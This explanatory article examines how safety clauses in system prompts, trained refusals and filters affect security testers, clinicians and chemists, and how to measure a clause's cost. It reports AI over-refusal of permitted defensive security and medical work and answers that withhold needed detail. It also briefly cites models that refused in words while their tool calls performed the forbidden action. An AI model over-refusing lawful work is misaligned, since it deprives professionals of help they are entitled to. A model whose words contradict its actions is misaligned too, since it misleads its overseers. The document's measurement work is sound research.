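# What safety instructions cost on professional tasks in security, medicine and chemistry

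## What a safety instruction is and why these three professions run into it

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies use these models in chat services, coding tools and the software that hospitals and laboratories use. The company that runs the service usually begins each conversation with a block of instructions called the system prompt, which covers matters such as the product's name, the tone of the answers and the subjects that call for caution. A safety clause is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to refuse, warn or take care, such as "Refuse requests that could cause harm."

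Safety clauses exist because the same service answers everyone, including people who mean harm. They also affect people whose lawful work resembles that harm. Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Clinicians ask how much of a dangerous drug a patient can take, and chemists ask what happens when hazardous substances mix. All three may get worse answers because of a clause meant to stop malicious users.

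### What the clauses look like

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes part of the system prompt for its consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the apps put this text at the start of every conversation, but updates to it do not apply to the API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products. A hospital or security firm that uses the API therefore writes its own system prompt and chooses its own safety clauses.

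The published prompts contain clauses for all three fields. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page with the prompt in English, the security clause begins "Claude does not write, explain, or work on malicious code". The ban covers exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and applies even when there is a good reason such as education. For chemistry, the same prompt rules out information for creating harmful substances and tells Claude not to assume that a researcher's purpose is legitimate. The drug clause in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lets Claude describe overdose signs and dangerous interactions of illegal substances, but not give protocols for dosing, timing or combinations. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared successive versions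 and found that this paragraph was new and that Anthropic leaves other parts of the full prompt unpublished.

Small differences in wording can determine whether a professional gets any help. Anthropic does not publish the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, but developers have captured copies. The copy in *Claude Code System Prompt*, from December 2025, permits authorized security testing and requires clear evidence of authorization for dual-use tools. The copy in *claude-code-reverse* restricts the model to defensive security tasks. A penetration tester could do much of a day's work under the December wording but very little under the defensive-only wording.

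### Clause, training or filter

Besides a safety clause, a trained refusal or a filter can stop an answer. A trained refusal is one the developer has taught the model to give to certain requests, even when the system prompt is empty. A filter is a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks them or sends them to another model.

Safety instructions in a system prompt add to the effect of a model's training. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 through the API with no system prompt, and again on claude.ai, its chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. The model already handled most single harmful requests well without the instructions, and they improved its handling further, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. This result is about harmful requests, so it doesn't show how the same instructions affected permitted ones.

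Sometimes a clause makes up for a weakness left by training. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely addressed this by updating the claude.ai system prompt while it worked on a training fix for later models. Deleting such a clause will probably bring the problem back.

Filters work outside the model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The filters sent requests in these areas to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user so. In tests where the filters blocked requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive security tasks. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to selected organizations, is the same underlying model with some of those filters lifted, so editing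 a system prompt cannot turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5.

Filters and instructions are less clearly separate in Anthropic's own apps. When a filter fires there, the company may send the model a reminder, and one of its reminders is about cybersecurity. A filter can therefore lead to an extra caution mid-conversation, on top of whatever the system prompt contains.

The source of a refusal determines what deleting a clause can change. If the clause alone caused the refusal, the model answers once the clause is deleted. If the model would have refused anyway, deleting the clause helps little on that task and may weaken the handling of harmful requests elsewhere. If a filter blocks the request, the professional needs a different model or verified access, a programme that relaxes restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for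 security professionals includes a notice that approved users may still meet "model refusals and classifier blocks" during allowed work. Training and filters can therefore each block allowed work even without a clause.

OpenAI (2025) makes a similar distinction in its published rules for model behaviour. Under these rules, a model follows the instructions of developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that stays within safe limits. Those categories still apply if a developer removes a safety clause.

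Over-refusal means refusing a request that the provider's own rules permit. If a penetration tester asks for an exploit on claude.ai and the model refuses, that is not an over-refusal, because Anthropic's clause for that site forbids the work even for legitimate purposes. It would be an over-refusal if Anthropic had approved the tester for such work. A model can therefore have a low over-refusal rate and still refuse much of a profession's ordinary work, if the rules forbid that work.

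Over-refusal rates also vary by subject. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But on security-related test cases in Claude Code, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor and also over-refused more often. The change came with a new model, which suggests that training caused it, though a change in the tool's prompt could have contributed.

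### The forms a loss takes

The plainest loss is a refusal. The professional sees it at once and can turn to a colleague, a reference book or another model.

An answer that leaves out the useful detail is harder to notice than a refusal, because it is polite and accurate but omits the number or step the user asked for. Some safety instructions are designed to produce such answers. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 advises that, in a conversation that seems risky, "saying less and giving shorter replies is safer". Under the same prompt, Claude should not give a dose of a child's over-the-counter medicine from memory if it cannot find the product's label. This is sensible for a parent at home, and the clause exempts healthcare professionals who ask for their work. Without that exemption, Claude would refer a paediatric nurse to a pharmacist, and an evaluation that counts only refusals would record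 the exchange as a success.

Filters transfer some requests to a weaker model, which still gives the user a full answer. By November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), blocked cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 went to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests went to Opus 5. The difference between models can matter. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. These figures are not for Opus 4.8, so the loss for a tester whose request goes to that model may be larger or smaller.

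How often transfers happen depends on who is using the model. Anthropic put them at fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch, but that average includes people who use the model for letters and spreadsheets. A penetration tester's sessions consist largely of requests the filter is meant to catch. The rate has also fallen quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that biology blocks fell by about 85% that August, though dual-use fields such as toxicology were still barred. Help Net Security then reported further falls of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. These figures cover blocks of every kind and do not show how many of the remaining blocks affect lawful work.

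The last form of loss is extra tokens or time. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. The clause costs almost nothing: at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a clause of fifty tokens adds a twentieth of a cent to each request. Warnings in the answer cost more because output tokens were five times the price, and they also take time to read. If a clause requires evidence of authorization, the tester has to write an explanation, often again in each new conversation. Verified access takes time as well. Anthropic aims to answer applications for defensive security work in two days and for penetration testing in two weeks, but it says penetration testing applications currently take longer.

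### Dual use and the three professions

A dual-use task is one whose result can be used for both legitimate work and harm. For example, a security tester hired to examine a company's servers may find one running outdated software and ask a model to help confirm that it still has a published flaw. The answer helps the company decide what to repair first, but an intruder could also use it to choose where to start an attack.

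In an equally ordinary case, a hospice nurse asks how much more of an opioid a patient can safely receive when the patient already takes a high daily dose. The nurse needs the answer to relieve the patient's pain without causing an overdose, but someone who wanted to cause one could use the same information.

A lab technician rearranging a storeroom asks which chemicals must never share a shelf because they give off toxic gas on contact. The technician wants to store them safely, but someone else might ask the same question in order to combine them. In all three professions, harmless and dangerous requests can be worded identically and differ in what the person does with the answer.

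Legitimate questions in these fields use many of the same words as harmful ones. Security testers write about exploits and malware, clinicians about overdoses and lethal drug interactions, and chemists about toxicity and explosions. An instruction to be careful with these subjects therefore applies to most of what these professionals ask a model. Filters have the same problem and can also affect related work. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension in June 2026, it added a filter that it said flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

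The model also cannot verify who is asking, since anyone can type "I am a nurse." Anthropic's clause on children's medicines tells the model to accept a user's claim to be a professional, while its clause on malicious code makes no exception for any stated purpose. A reason for the stricter approach is that, as Anthropic warns, sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Anthropic also notes that real research could look alarming, and gives the example of the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Proving identity takes more than a conversation. For its security programme, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie, and it requires organizations to give their registration details.

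The clause usually withholds the information the professional needs. A nurse already knows that opioids can stop a patient's breathing and needs a specific number. A security tester has read the public description of a flaw and needs to know whether a particular server is exposed. General caution helps a layperson, who may not know that a danger exists, but it repeats what a specialist already knows. A partial answer can therefore be no more useful to a professional than a refusal, even though it looks like a fair compromise.

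### Prompt optimizers

Firms that build on language models can use a prompt optimizer to word their system prompts. This is software, often itself a language model, that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. If the score counts only completed professional tasks, a safety clause that causes even a few refusals lowers it, and the optimizer may keep a version without the clause. It can delete the clause in one pass, but it doesn't change the model's training or the provider's filters.

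## How to measure the cost of one clause

A firm deciding whether to keep a safety clause has to weigh what it prevents against its clause cost, which is the success rate on permitted tasks without the clause minus the rate with it. An evaluator can measure both rates in one experiment by running the same tasks through the same system with and without the clause, then attributing the difference to the clause. The hard parts are keeping everything else the same and choosing tasks that could reveal a loss.

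### Holding the system still

The evaluator first holds constant the model version, the tools, the filters and the rest of the system prompt. On a hosted service, these can change without any action by the firm. Anthropic loosened its biology filter for Fable 5 in August 2026. A chemistry firm that tested its prompt with the clause in July and without it in September would have mistaken the effect of the looser filter for the effect of deleting the clause. The evaluator can avoid this by running each task with every version of the prompt within a few minutes.

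In *LPS-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use software tools. They accessed commercial models through third-party gateways and could not verify the exact versions. They compared task success under two prompts only on four open models, which they ran on their own server.

Filter blocks need a separate record, and researchers disagree about how to count them. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) leaves blocked responses out of its scores, while *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology prompts, counts them as refusals. When measuring the cost of a clause, it makes sense to count a blocked task as a failure, since the professional got no answer, and to log the filter as the cause. If the service hands the request to another model, the log should name the model that answered.

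The evaluator should also keep the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, at the firm's usual setting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier results because the change can alter the average score and make scores vary more from question to question.

### Choosing the tasks

The most important tasks are requests that the firm's own testers, nurses or chemists have typed, each with a written criterion for success. The original wording matters. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of prompts from a cyber-defence competition, includes a request that a model refused but answered after the researchers reworded it.

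Before the first run, the evaluator should decide which tasks are permitted, using the provider's rules rather than the clause. If the evaluator drops every task the clause forbids, the clause cannot cause a wrongful refusal, and its cost will look close to zero.

Ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a meeting or drafting a letter, show whether the clause affects unrelated work. Chen and colleagues built such tasks by removing the risk from 56 cases in their safety test while keeping the same steps and tools.

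The should-refuse set, which contains requests the model ought to decline, works best when those requests resemble the permitted ones. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), for example, includes benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each request. A model that reacts only to alarming vocabulary will treat all three versions alike, so the evaluator will be able to identify it.

### Running three versions of the prompt

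Every task runs with the clause, without it, and with a neutral sentence of about the same length in its place, such as "Write your answers in clear and complete sentences." The neutral sentence is a control, because any extra text can change a model's answers.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) shows how large the effect of prompt length can be. When a model was given several candidate solutions to a problem and asked for a final answer, it did worse than when it solved the problem from scratch. Much of the loss remained when the researchers replaced the candidates with solutions of similar length to unrelated problems. That prompt was about 18,700 tokens long, so a fifty-token clause will probably have a far smaller length effect. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that without such a control, researchers cannot separate the effect of a prompt's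 length from the effect of its content.

The neutral sentence should ask for something harmless that the model would do anyway. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. It tested a reminder not to see false correlations, and its placeholder asked for a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. Both texts changed the model's internal activity related to structure and instructions, but only the reminder substantially increased the activity related to analytical reasoning.

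A firm considering deleting the clause should compare it with no clause, since that is what it would have afterwards. A firm considering rewording the clause should compare it with the neutral sentence, because a new wording will still take up space. If success is 78.4% without the clause, 77.9% with the neutral sentence and 70.2% with the clause, deleting the clause would recover 8.2 percentage points, and rewording it would recover about 7.7 at best.

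### Scoring completed work

Counting refusals misses answers that leave out the useful detail, and an automated grader can easily miss them too. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a small language model to sort responses into six types, and one person independently labelled 105 of them. Their labels matched on 18 of the 21 responses that the person called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the person called safe help, meaning limited assistance in place of a full answer. The model marked 15 of those 27 as plain compliance. It was given only the response, without the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that the person had applied the categories inconsistently in places, so the true error rate is uncertain.

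A better grader is given the request and a specific criterion, such as "names the correct maximum dose" or "identifies which of the four servers is exposed." For agents, the grader should check the finished work rather than the closing message. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports 219 cases where a model refused in words while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action, even with a safety instruction in the prompt. All six models tested did this.

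With each task scored, the success rate is

S = (1 − r) × q

where r is the share of permitted tasks that the model refuses and q is the share of answered tasks that it completes successfully. Here is an invented example.

| | Refusal rate (r) | Success among answered tasks (q) | Overall success (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the clause | 2% | 80% | 78.4% |
| With the clause | 10% | 78% | 70.2% |

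The clause cost is 78.4 − 70.2 = 8.2 percentage points. To see where it comes from, the evaluator can write r₀ and q₀ for the values without the clause and r₁ and q₁ for the values with it. The cost then splits into two parts:

S₀ − S₁ = (r₁ − r₀) × q₀ + (1 − r₁) × (q₀ − q₁)

The extra refusals lowered the success rate by 0.08 × 0.80, or 6.4 points, and the worse answers lowered it by 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8 points, for a total of 8.2. The first figure is smaller than the 8-point rise in refusals because one in five of those tasks would have failed anyway. An evaluator who reported only the 8-point rise would have come close to the total by luck, because counting tasks that would have failed anyway roughly offsets leaving out the worse answers.

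The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If the evaluator values the lost tasks at the lower success rate of 78%, refusals account for 6.2 points and worse answers for 2.0, with the same total.

A more serious problem with q is that the model answers a different set of tasks in each condition. If the clause makes the model refuse the hardest tasks, q can rise even though no answer has improved. To check for this, the evaluator can recalculate q using only the tasks that the model answered in both conditions.

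### Comparing task by task

The evaluator runs both versions of the prompt on the same tasks and can record whether the result changed on each one. Miller recommends this paired comparison because some tasks are hard under any prompt, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the noise. He gives the standard error of the average difference, which measures how much that average would vary by chance, as √(Var(d)/n), where d is the difference in score on each task and n is the number of tasks.

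Suppose the invented example used 500 permitted tasks, and the model completed 392 without the clause and 351 with it, with 51 tasks succeeding only without the clause and 10 only with it. The standard error is about 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the clause cost runs from 5.2 to 11.2 points. If the evaluator treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, the interval would widen to between 2.8 and 13.6 points.

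Detecting a small loss takes many tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes a calculator for the number of tasks a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. The standard approximation behind it gives about 440 tasks per condition for the 8.2-point drop and about 6,900 for a 2-point drop. Pairing also greatly reduces the number needed. If only 5% of tasks change their result between conditions, roughly 1,000 tasks are enough to detect a 2-point drop.

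Many firms will not have 1,000 tasks, or even 200. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable below a few hundred items. An exact McNemar test is an alternative for small samples. It uses only the tasks whose result changed and calculates how likely a split at least this lopsided would be if the clause made no difference.

### Common errors

An evaluator who tests the prompt only with the clause will attribute every refusal to the clause, including those that come from training. In the invented example, the model refuses 10% of tasks with the clause and 2% without it. For a model with stricter training, the trained refusals could easily outnumber those the clause adds. Anthropic had the baseline needed to avoid this error when it compared Opus 5 with and without its claude.ai prompt.

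Another mistake is to count repeated runs of a task as separate tasks. A model's answers vary, so it is sensible to run each task several times, but running 50 tasks ten times each gives less information than running 500 different tasks. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, ten runs per question would cut the variance of the measured success rate by 60%, while ten times as many questions would cut it by 90%. In that case, an evaluator who treated the 500 answers from 50 tasks as independent would report a standard error half its true size.

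The remedy is to average the ten results for each task and calculate the error across the 50 averages. Related tasks, such as six questions about one patient, need similar treatment. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times larger.

Testing only harmless tasks hides the harm a clause does to professional work. In a test of 100 tasks, 90 might be letters and summaries that the clause doesn't affect, and 10 might be dual-use tasks on which success falls from 80% to 50%. The overall success rate then falls by only 3 points, but a security team that does the dual-use tasks loses more than a third of its successful work. Evaluators should therefore report results for professional and ordinary tasks separately. Leaving out the should-refuse set biases the test against the clause, because the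 test then measures only its drawbacks, and deleting the clause will nearly always look like an improvement.

### What the general over-refusal tests measure

Researchers have built several public tests for over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It showed that several leading models of the time refused harmless requests because they overreacted to particular words. System prompts changed this behaviour, but they did not consistently make models safe without causing more needless refusals.

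*OR-Bench* (2024) later introduced a method for generating such prompts automatically in large numbers. It defines over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible, and gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. That definition does not depend on what the provider's rules allow, so a model that follows a strict rule can score badly.

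FORTRESS pairs each of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts, on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, with a benign prompt that a model ought to answer. A language model grades the responses against a list of yes-or-no questions. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) adapts the approach to South Korea, and its benign prompts share similar keywords with the adversarial ones but have a clearly innocent purpose.

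These tests score a whole system. If a model refuses 5% of the safe prompts, the cause could be its training, its system prompt or a filter. Running the test with and without the clause solves that problem, but the prompts are still mostly general questions rather than the tasks a penetration tester or pharmacist does at work. They also test mainly whether the model helps at all, so they measure r better than q.

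### Studies that compare prompts

Several studies from 2026 made with-and-without comparisons, or something close to them. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the most systematic one, testing 13 models on the same requests under 72 system prompts, covering eight kinds of instruction, each at three levels of detail and in three wordings. They wanted to know whether an instruction helps a model tell safe requests from unsafe ones or just makes it refuse more of both.

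To separate these effects they used signal detection theory, which has two measures. With H for the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F for the share of safe ones,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling the requests apart. A lower c means it is readier to refuse anything.

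Instructions to refuse unsafe requests gave an average c of 0.302, against 0.553 for instructions to answer directly, and c was lower in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied by model. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, these values of c imply that the instruction to refuse raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse without reliably improving d′, so a longer, more precise clause may lead to more refusals of safe requests than a vague one.

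The main analysis compared one instruction with another and left out the runs with no system prompt, so its figures do not measure the cost of a clause. The three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests each in this part of the study.

Two other comparisons found that safety prompts affected responses to harmless requests to very different degrees. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a prompt that asks for psychologically informed refusals. It raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 59.0% to 78.5% and of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), that model's standard system message raised its safety score on the FORTRESS adversarial prompts from 55.4 to 67.0 and lowered its score on their benign counterparts only from 97.4 to 96.4. The second result comes from the model's own developer. The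 tests and models also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to the prompts alone. Both studies added a whole prompt, so neither can show which sentence caused the changes.

Chen and colleagues measured completed tasks, which is closer to what a firm needs. On their 56 harmless tasks, a safety-aware prompt changed the number completed by the four open models by −5, −3, 0 and +2 (−8.9, −5.4, 0 and +3.6 percentage points). Even if the five lost tasks were the only ones whose result changed, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The study is therefore compatible with a safety clause substantially reducing task completion on some models and with it causing no reduction.

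Programming studies have larger samples. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) added a one-sentence request for secure code to each of 450 tasks. The share of working programs barely changed, but the share that were both working and secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models. *CodeAssay* (2026) found that a security-focused prompt did not significantly change correctness for any of seven models, and no difference exceeded 2.7%. The code became longer and more branching, a drawback that pass rates don't measure.

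*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found a much larger loss. It tested assistants that had stored a user's insecure coding habits, then added explicit security requirements. Vulnerabilities fell by 19.7 to 33.6 points, but ChatGPT's average pass rate fell by as much as 15.9 points and Gemini's by 6.0. In one case, ChatGPT wrote code that accepted only a fixed list of software packages, so it failed valid tests.

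These instructions tell a model to work carefully, and the programming tasks give it little reason to refuse, so the results bear mainly on q. A clause that tells a model to refuse harmful requests will probably hurt performance mainly through r, and only on dual-use tasks, which these studies were not designed to test.

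## Security evaluations: penetration testing, exploit and malware analysis

CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, includes a "false refusal rate", the share of legitimate requests that a model declines. According to *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study by researchers at the AI testing and data company Scale AI, CyberSecEval 2's test cases are synthetic. The researchers wanted requests that defenders had typed while under attack.

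### Requests from a student competition

The researchers collected 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems while professional attackers try to break in. Each conversation had one request and one reply, on tasks such as analysing malware, configuring firewalls and reading logs. The contest's rules allowed all of this work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

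The replies came from three models released in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Overall, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis, where defenders read records of what a system has done.

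Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained a word from the paper's list of eleven common in attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups contain different prompts about different tasks, so the gap reflects the type of work as well as the words, although the paper calls the groups semantically equivalent.

A further analysis suggests that the models were responding to more than individual words. The researchers trained a program to predict refusals and measured how often it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.57 when it used only the attack vocabulary and statements of authorization, and 0.83 when it used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning. A defender who avoided all of the attack vocabulary would therefore still get refusals on some subjects.

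### When users say they are authorized

Surprisingly, models refused more often when users said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization, the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others.

This gap could arise because people explain themselves when a request sounds alarming. To test that, the researchers had a language model remove the statements of authorization while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which supports their view that the statements contributed, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. But models vary from run to run, and the researchers do not report sending the original wording a second time, so some of the drop may be chance.

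The study's highest rate, 50.0%, was for prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorization. Only about ten conversations fit that description, judging by the published percentages, so the figure is weak evidence.

Newer models may treat claims of authorization differently. According to Anthropic's policy experts, Claude Opus 4.8 gave more weight to the harm a request could lead to than to the purpose a user claimed. This would make such a claim less useful to a genuine tester, but it doesn't show that the claim increases refusals.

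The researchers also warn that a system prompt telling an automated security agent that it has authorization could make it refuse more. However, they tested such statements only from users, and a model may give more weight to one from the company that deployed it.

### How far the competition figures can be trusted

The researchers identified refusals with software that searched each reply for certain phrases. Some are clear refusals, such as "I cannot help", but others are warnings that can easily appear in a helpful answer, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A model that explains what a suspicious file does may well call it potentially malicious, and answers about hardening often describe what an attacker could use a setting for. The software would record an answer containing either warning as a refusal, which may have inflated the rates for the tasks with the highest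 refusal rates. Log analysis had no refusals even though those answers also discuss suspicious activity, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the paper does not give the number of prompts for each task.

Three of the researchers checked the software by labelling 200 replies themselves. The software marked 50% as refusals and the researchers marked 35%, and their labels matched on 80% of replies. These figures imply that 65 replies were marked as refusals by both, 35 by the software only, 5 by the researchers only and 95 by neither.

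| | Researchers: refusal | Researchers: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Software: refusal | 65 | 35 |
| Software: not a refusal | 5 | 95 |

The paper concludes that its refusal rates are upper bounds, which is probably true of the high rates but less clear for the overall rate. The software flagged half of the 200 checked replies but only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample was not representative. If the same error rates held across the full set, about 35% of the 291 flagged replies would be false alarms, but the software would also have missed about 5% of the other 2,099. These errors would nearly cancel, giving an overall rate of 12.3%.

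The differences between groups shrink under the same correction. The refusal rate for prompts with attack vocabulary falls from 30.5% to about 23%, and the rate for other prompts rises from 11.2% to about 12%. Models would then be about twice as likely to refuse prompts with attack vocabulary, rather than the 2.7 times the paper reports. This is a rough estimate because the miss rate is based on only five replies.

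The software's "refusals" also include generic guidance that avoids useful detail, so the 12.2% mixes plain refusals with some partial answers. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post by one of the researchers, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that the total would be higher if unhelpful answers were included. The paper's definition is safer to use. Campbell also writes that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way, but gives no figures.

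The study does not show whether the refusals affected the contest. Its methods section describes a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but the results leave it out. A student who received a refusal could reword the request, use another model or do the job by hand, and the study did not follow conversations past the first reply.

The study did not test a safety clause, which is its main limit for a firm deciding whether to include one. The paper describes no system prompt, so the refusals presumably came from the models' training or the providers' filters. The study estimates r₀, the refusal rate without the clause, and deleting a clause would not reduce those refusals. The rates are also for 2024 models and may be a poor guide to current ones.

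### Claude Code with and without its safety instructions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, describes a test of how the model handled security requests in Claude Code under different instructions. One set contains 61 permitted requests, some dual-use and some harmless, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or analysing data from a penetration test. A second set contains 49 malicious requests that the model should refuse, such as help with creating malware. Anthropic ran each request ten times with Claude Code's usual tools.

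The tests were run first without extra instructions, then with two added. One was Claude Code's system prompt with additional instructions. The other was a reminder, attached whenever the model read a file, to consider whether the file was malicious. These cautions increased every model's success on the permitted requests.

| Model | Permitted: without | Permitted: with | Malicious refused: without | Malicious refused: with |
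|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 91.75% | 95.59% | 83.20% | 99.59% |
| Opus 4.5 | 93.07% | 96.52% | 77.80% | 97.35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 96.56% | 98.20% | 63.06% | 95.10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84.92% | 86.07% | 69.39% | 96.73% |
| Opus 4.1 | 94.43% | 98.52% | 48.16% | 84.29% |

The last row comes from the Opus 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic used the same test. The clause cost for Opus 4.6 is 91.75 − 95.59 = −3.84 points. The negative cost means the model did better on permitted work with the instructions, and it also gained 16.39 points on refusing malicious requests.

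With the instructions in place, success on permitted requests in the table ranged from 86.07% for Haiku 4.5 to 98.52% for Opus 4.1, a gap of more than 12 points. The instructions changed each model's score by at most about 4 points. A security team using Haiku 4.5 would probably gain more from switching models than from editing the prompt.

The success rate mostly reflects whether the model helped at all. Anthropic described Opus 4.5's small shortfall against Opus 4.1 as around ten additional refusals in 610 tests, and it published no measure of answer quality. The test therefore provides a good deal of information about r but little about q. It also mixes dual-use requests with harmless ones. If half of the 61 requests were harmless and the model completed all the harmless ones, Opus 4.6's success on the dual-use half would have risen from 83.5% to about 91.2%, and both the gain and the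 remaining loss would be larger than the published figures suggest.

### Why cautions might help

Anthropic does not explain the gain or include the prompt in the system card. One likely reason for the gain is that the prompt contained permissions as well as warnings. The December 2025 copy of Claude Code's system prompt, for example, permits authorized security testing. If the tested prompt contained similar text, it specified which security work to accept. Without such instructions, a model may misjudge whether to accept a request to scan a network.

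The system prompt may also have helped by describing the setting. The same request could look more ordinary to a model told that it is a programming assistant working in a developer's project. The gain could therefore be unrelated to the safety instructions, since the comparison was between the entire Claude Code prompt and no prompt.

The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because Anthropic added the system prompt and the file reminder together. Either one could have produced the gain, and one could have caused a loss that the other outweighed. Measuring their separate effects would take four runs: one with neither, one with only the system prompt, one with only the reminder, and one with both. To measure the effect of the safety clauses, Anthropic would also need to test the system prompt with only those sentences removed.

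In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, instructions to refuse mainly made models more likely to refuse any request, safe or unsafe. Unlike those instructions, the Claude Code instructions made Opus 4.6 refuse more malicious requests and fewer permitted ones, if every unsuccessful permitted run counts as a refusal. On the same assumption, the model's d′, a signal detection measure of how well it tells safe requests from unsafe ones, rose from about 2.4 to about 4.3. The second figure is imprecise because the model refused almost every malicious request, leaving very few errors to measure.

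Anthropic's consumer chat prompt seems to have the more familiar effect of increasing refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares models on claude.ai with the same models on the API without a system prompt, using sensitive but acceptable requests in 16 policy areas. Opus 4.8 refused 0.36% of them without the system prompt and 0.49% on claude.ai, while Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40% and 0.91%. Its safe responses to harmful requests rose from 97.98% to 99.17%. The refusal rates are tiny and the requests are not security work, but the increase contrasts with Claude Code, where failures on permitted work fell. Anthropic wrote one prompt for the general public and the other for programmers, so wording is a plausible reason for the difference.

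### How certain the gain is

Opus 4.6's gain of 3.84 points is less precise than it looks, because it amounts to about 23 of 610 runs. How much evidence those runs provide depends on how consistently the model responds to the same request.

If all 610 runs were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.4 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.1 to 6.6 points, so the gain would be unlikely to be chance. If instead the model responded the same way each time it saw a given request, the effective sample size would be only 61, the number of requests. The standard error would then be about 4.4 points and the interval would run from −4.8 to 12.5 points, which includes a substantial loss.

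Comparing the same requests under both conditions would narrow that second interval, but Anthropic does not publish results for each request. The gain could come from two or three requests that the model always refused without the instructions and always answered with them. If three requests changed this way and none changed the other way, an exact McNemar test would give p = 0.25, which is weak evidence.

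All five models improved, so chance is a less convincing explanation. But Anthropic made all five and tested them on the same 61 requests, so a few unusual requests could have moved all the scores together. The instructions probably did not seriously harm permitted work, but the evidence that they improved it is weaker.

The effect on malicious requests is much clearer, with Opus 4.6 gaining 16.39 points. Even if the sample size were only the 49 requests, the standard error would be about 5.4 points, and the confidence interval would stay well above zero.

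### The same test in later releases

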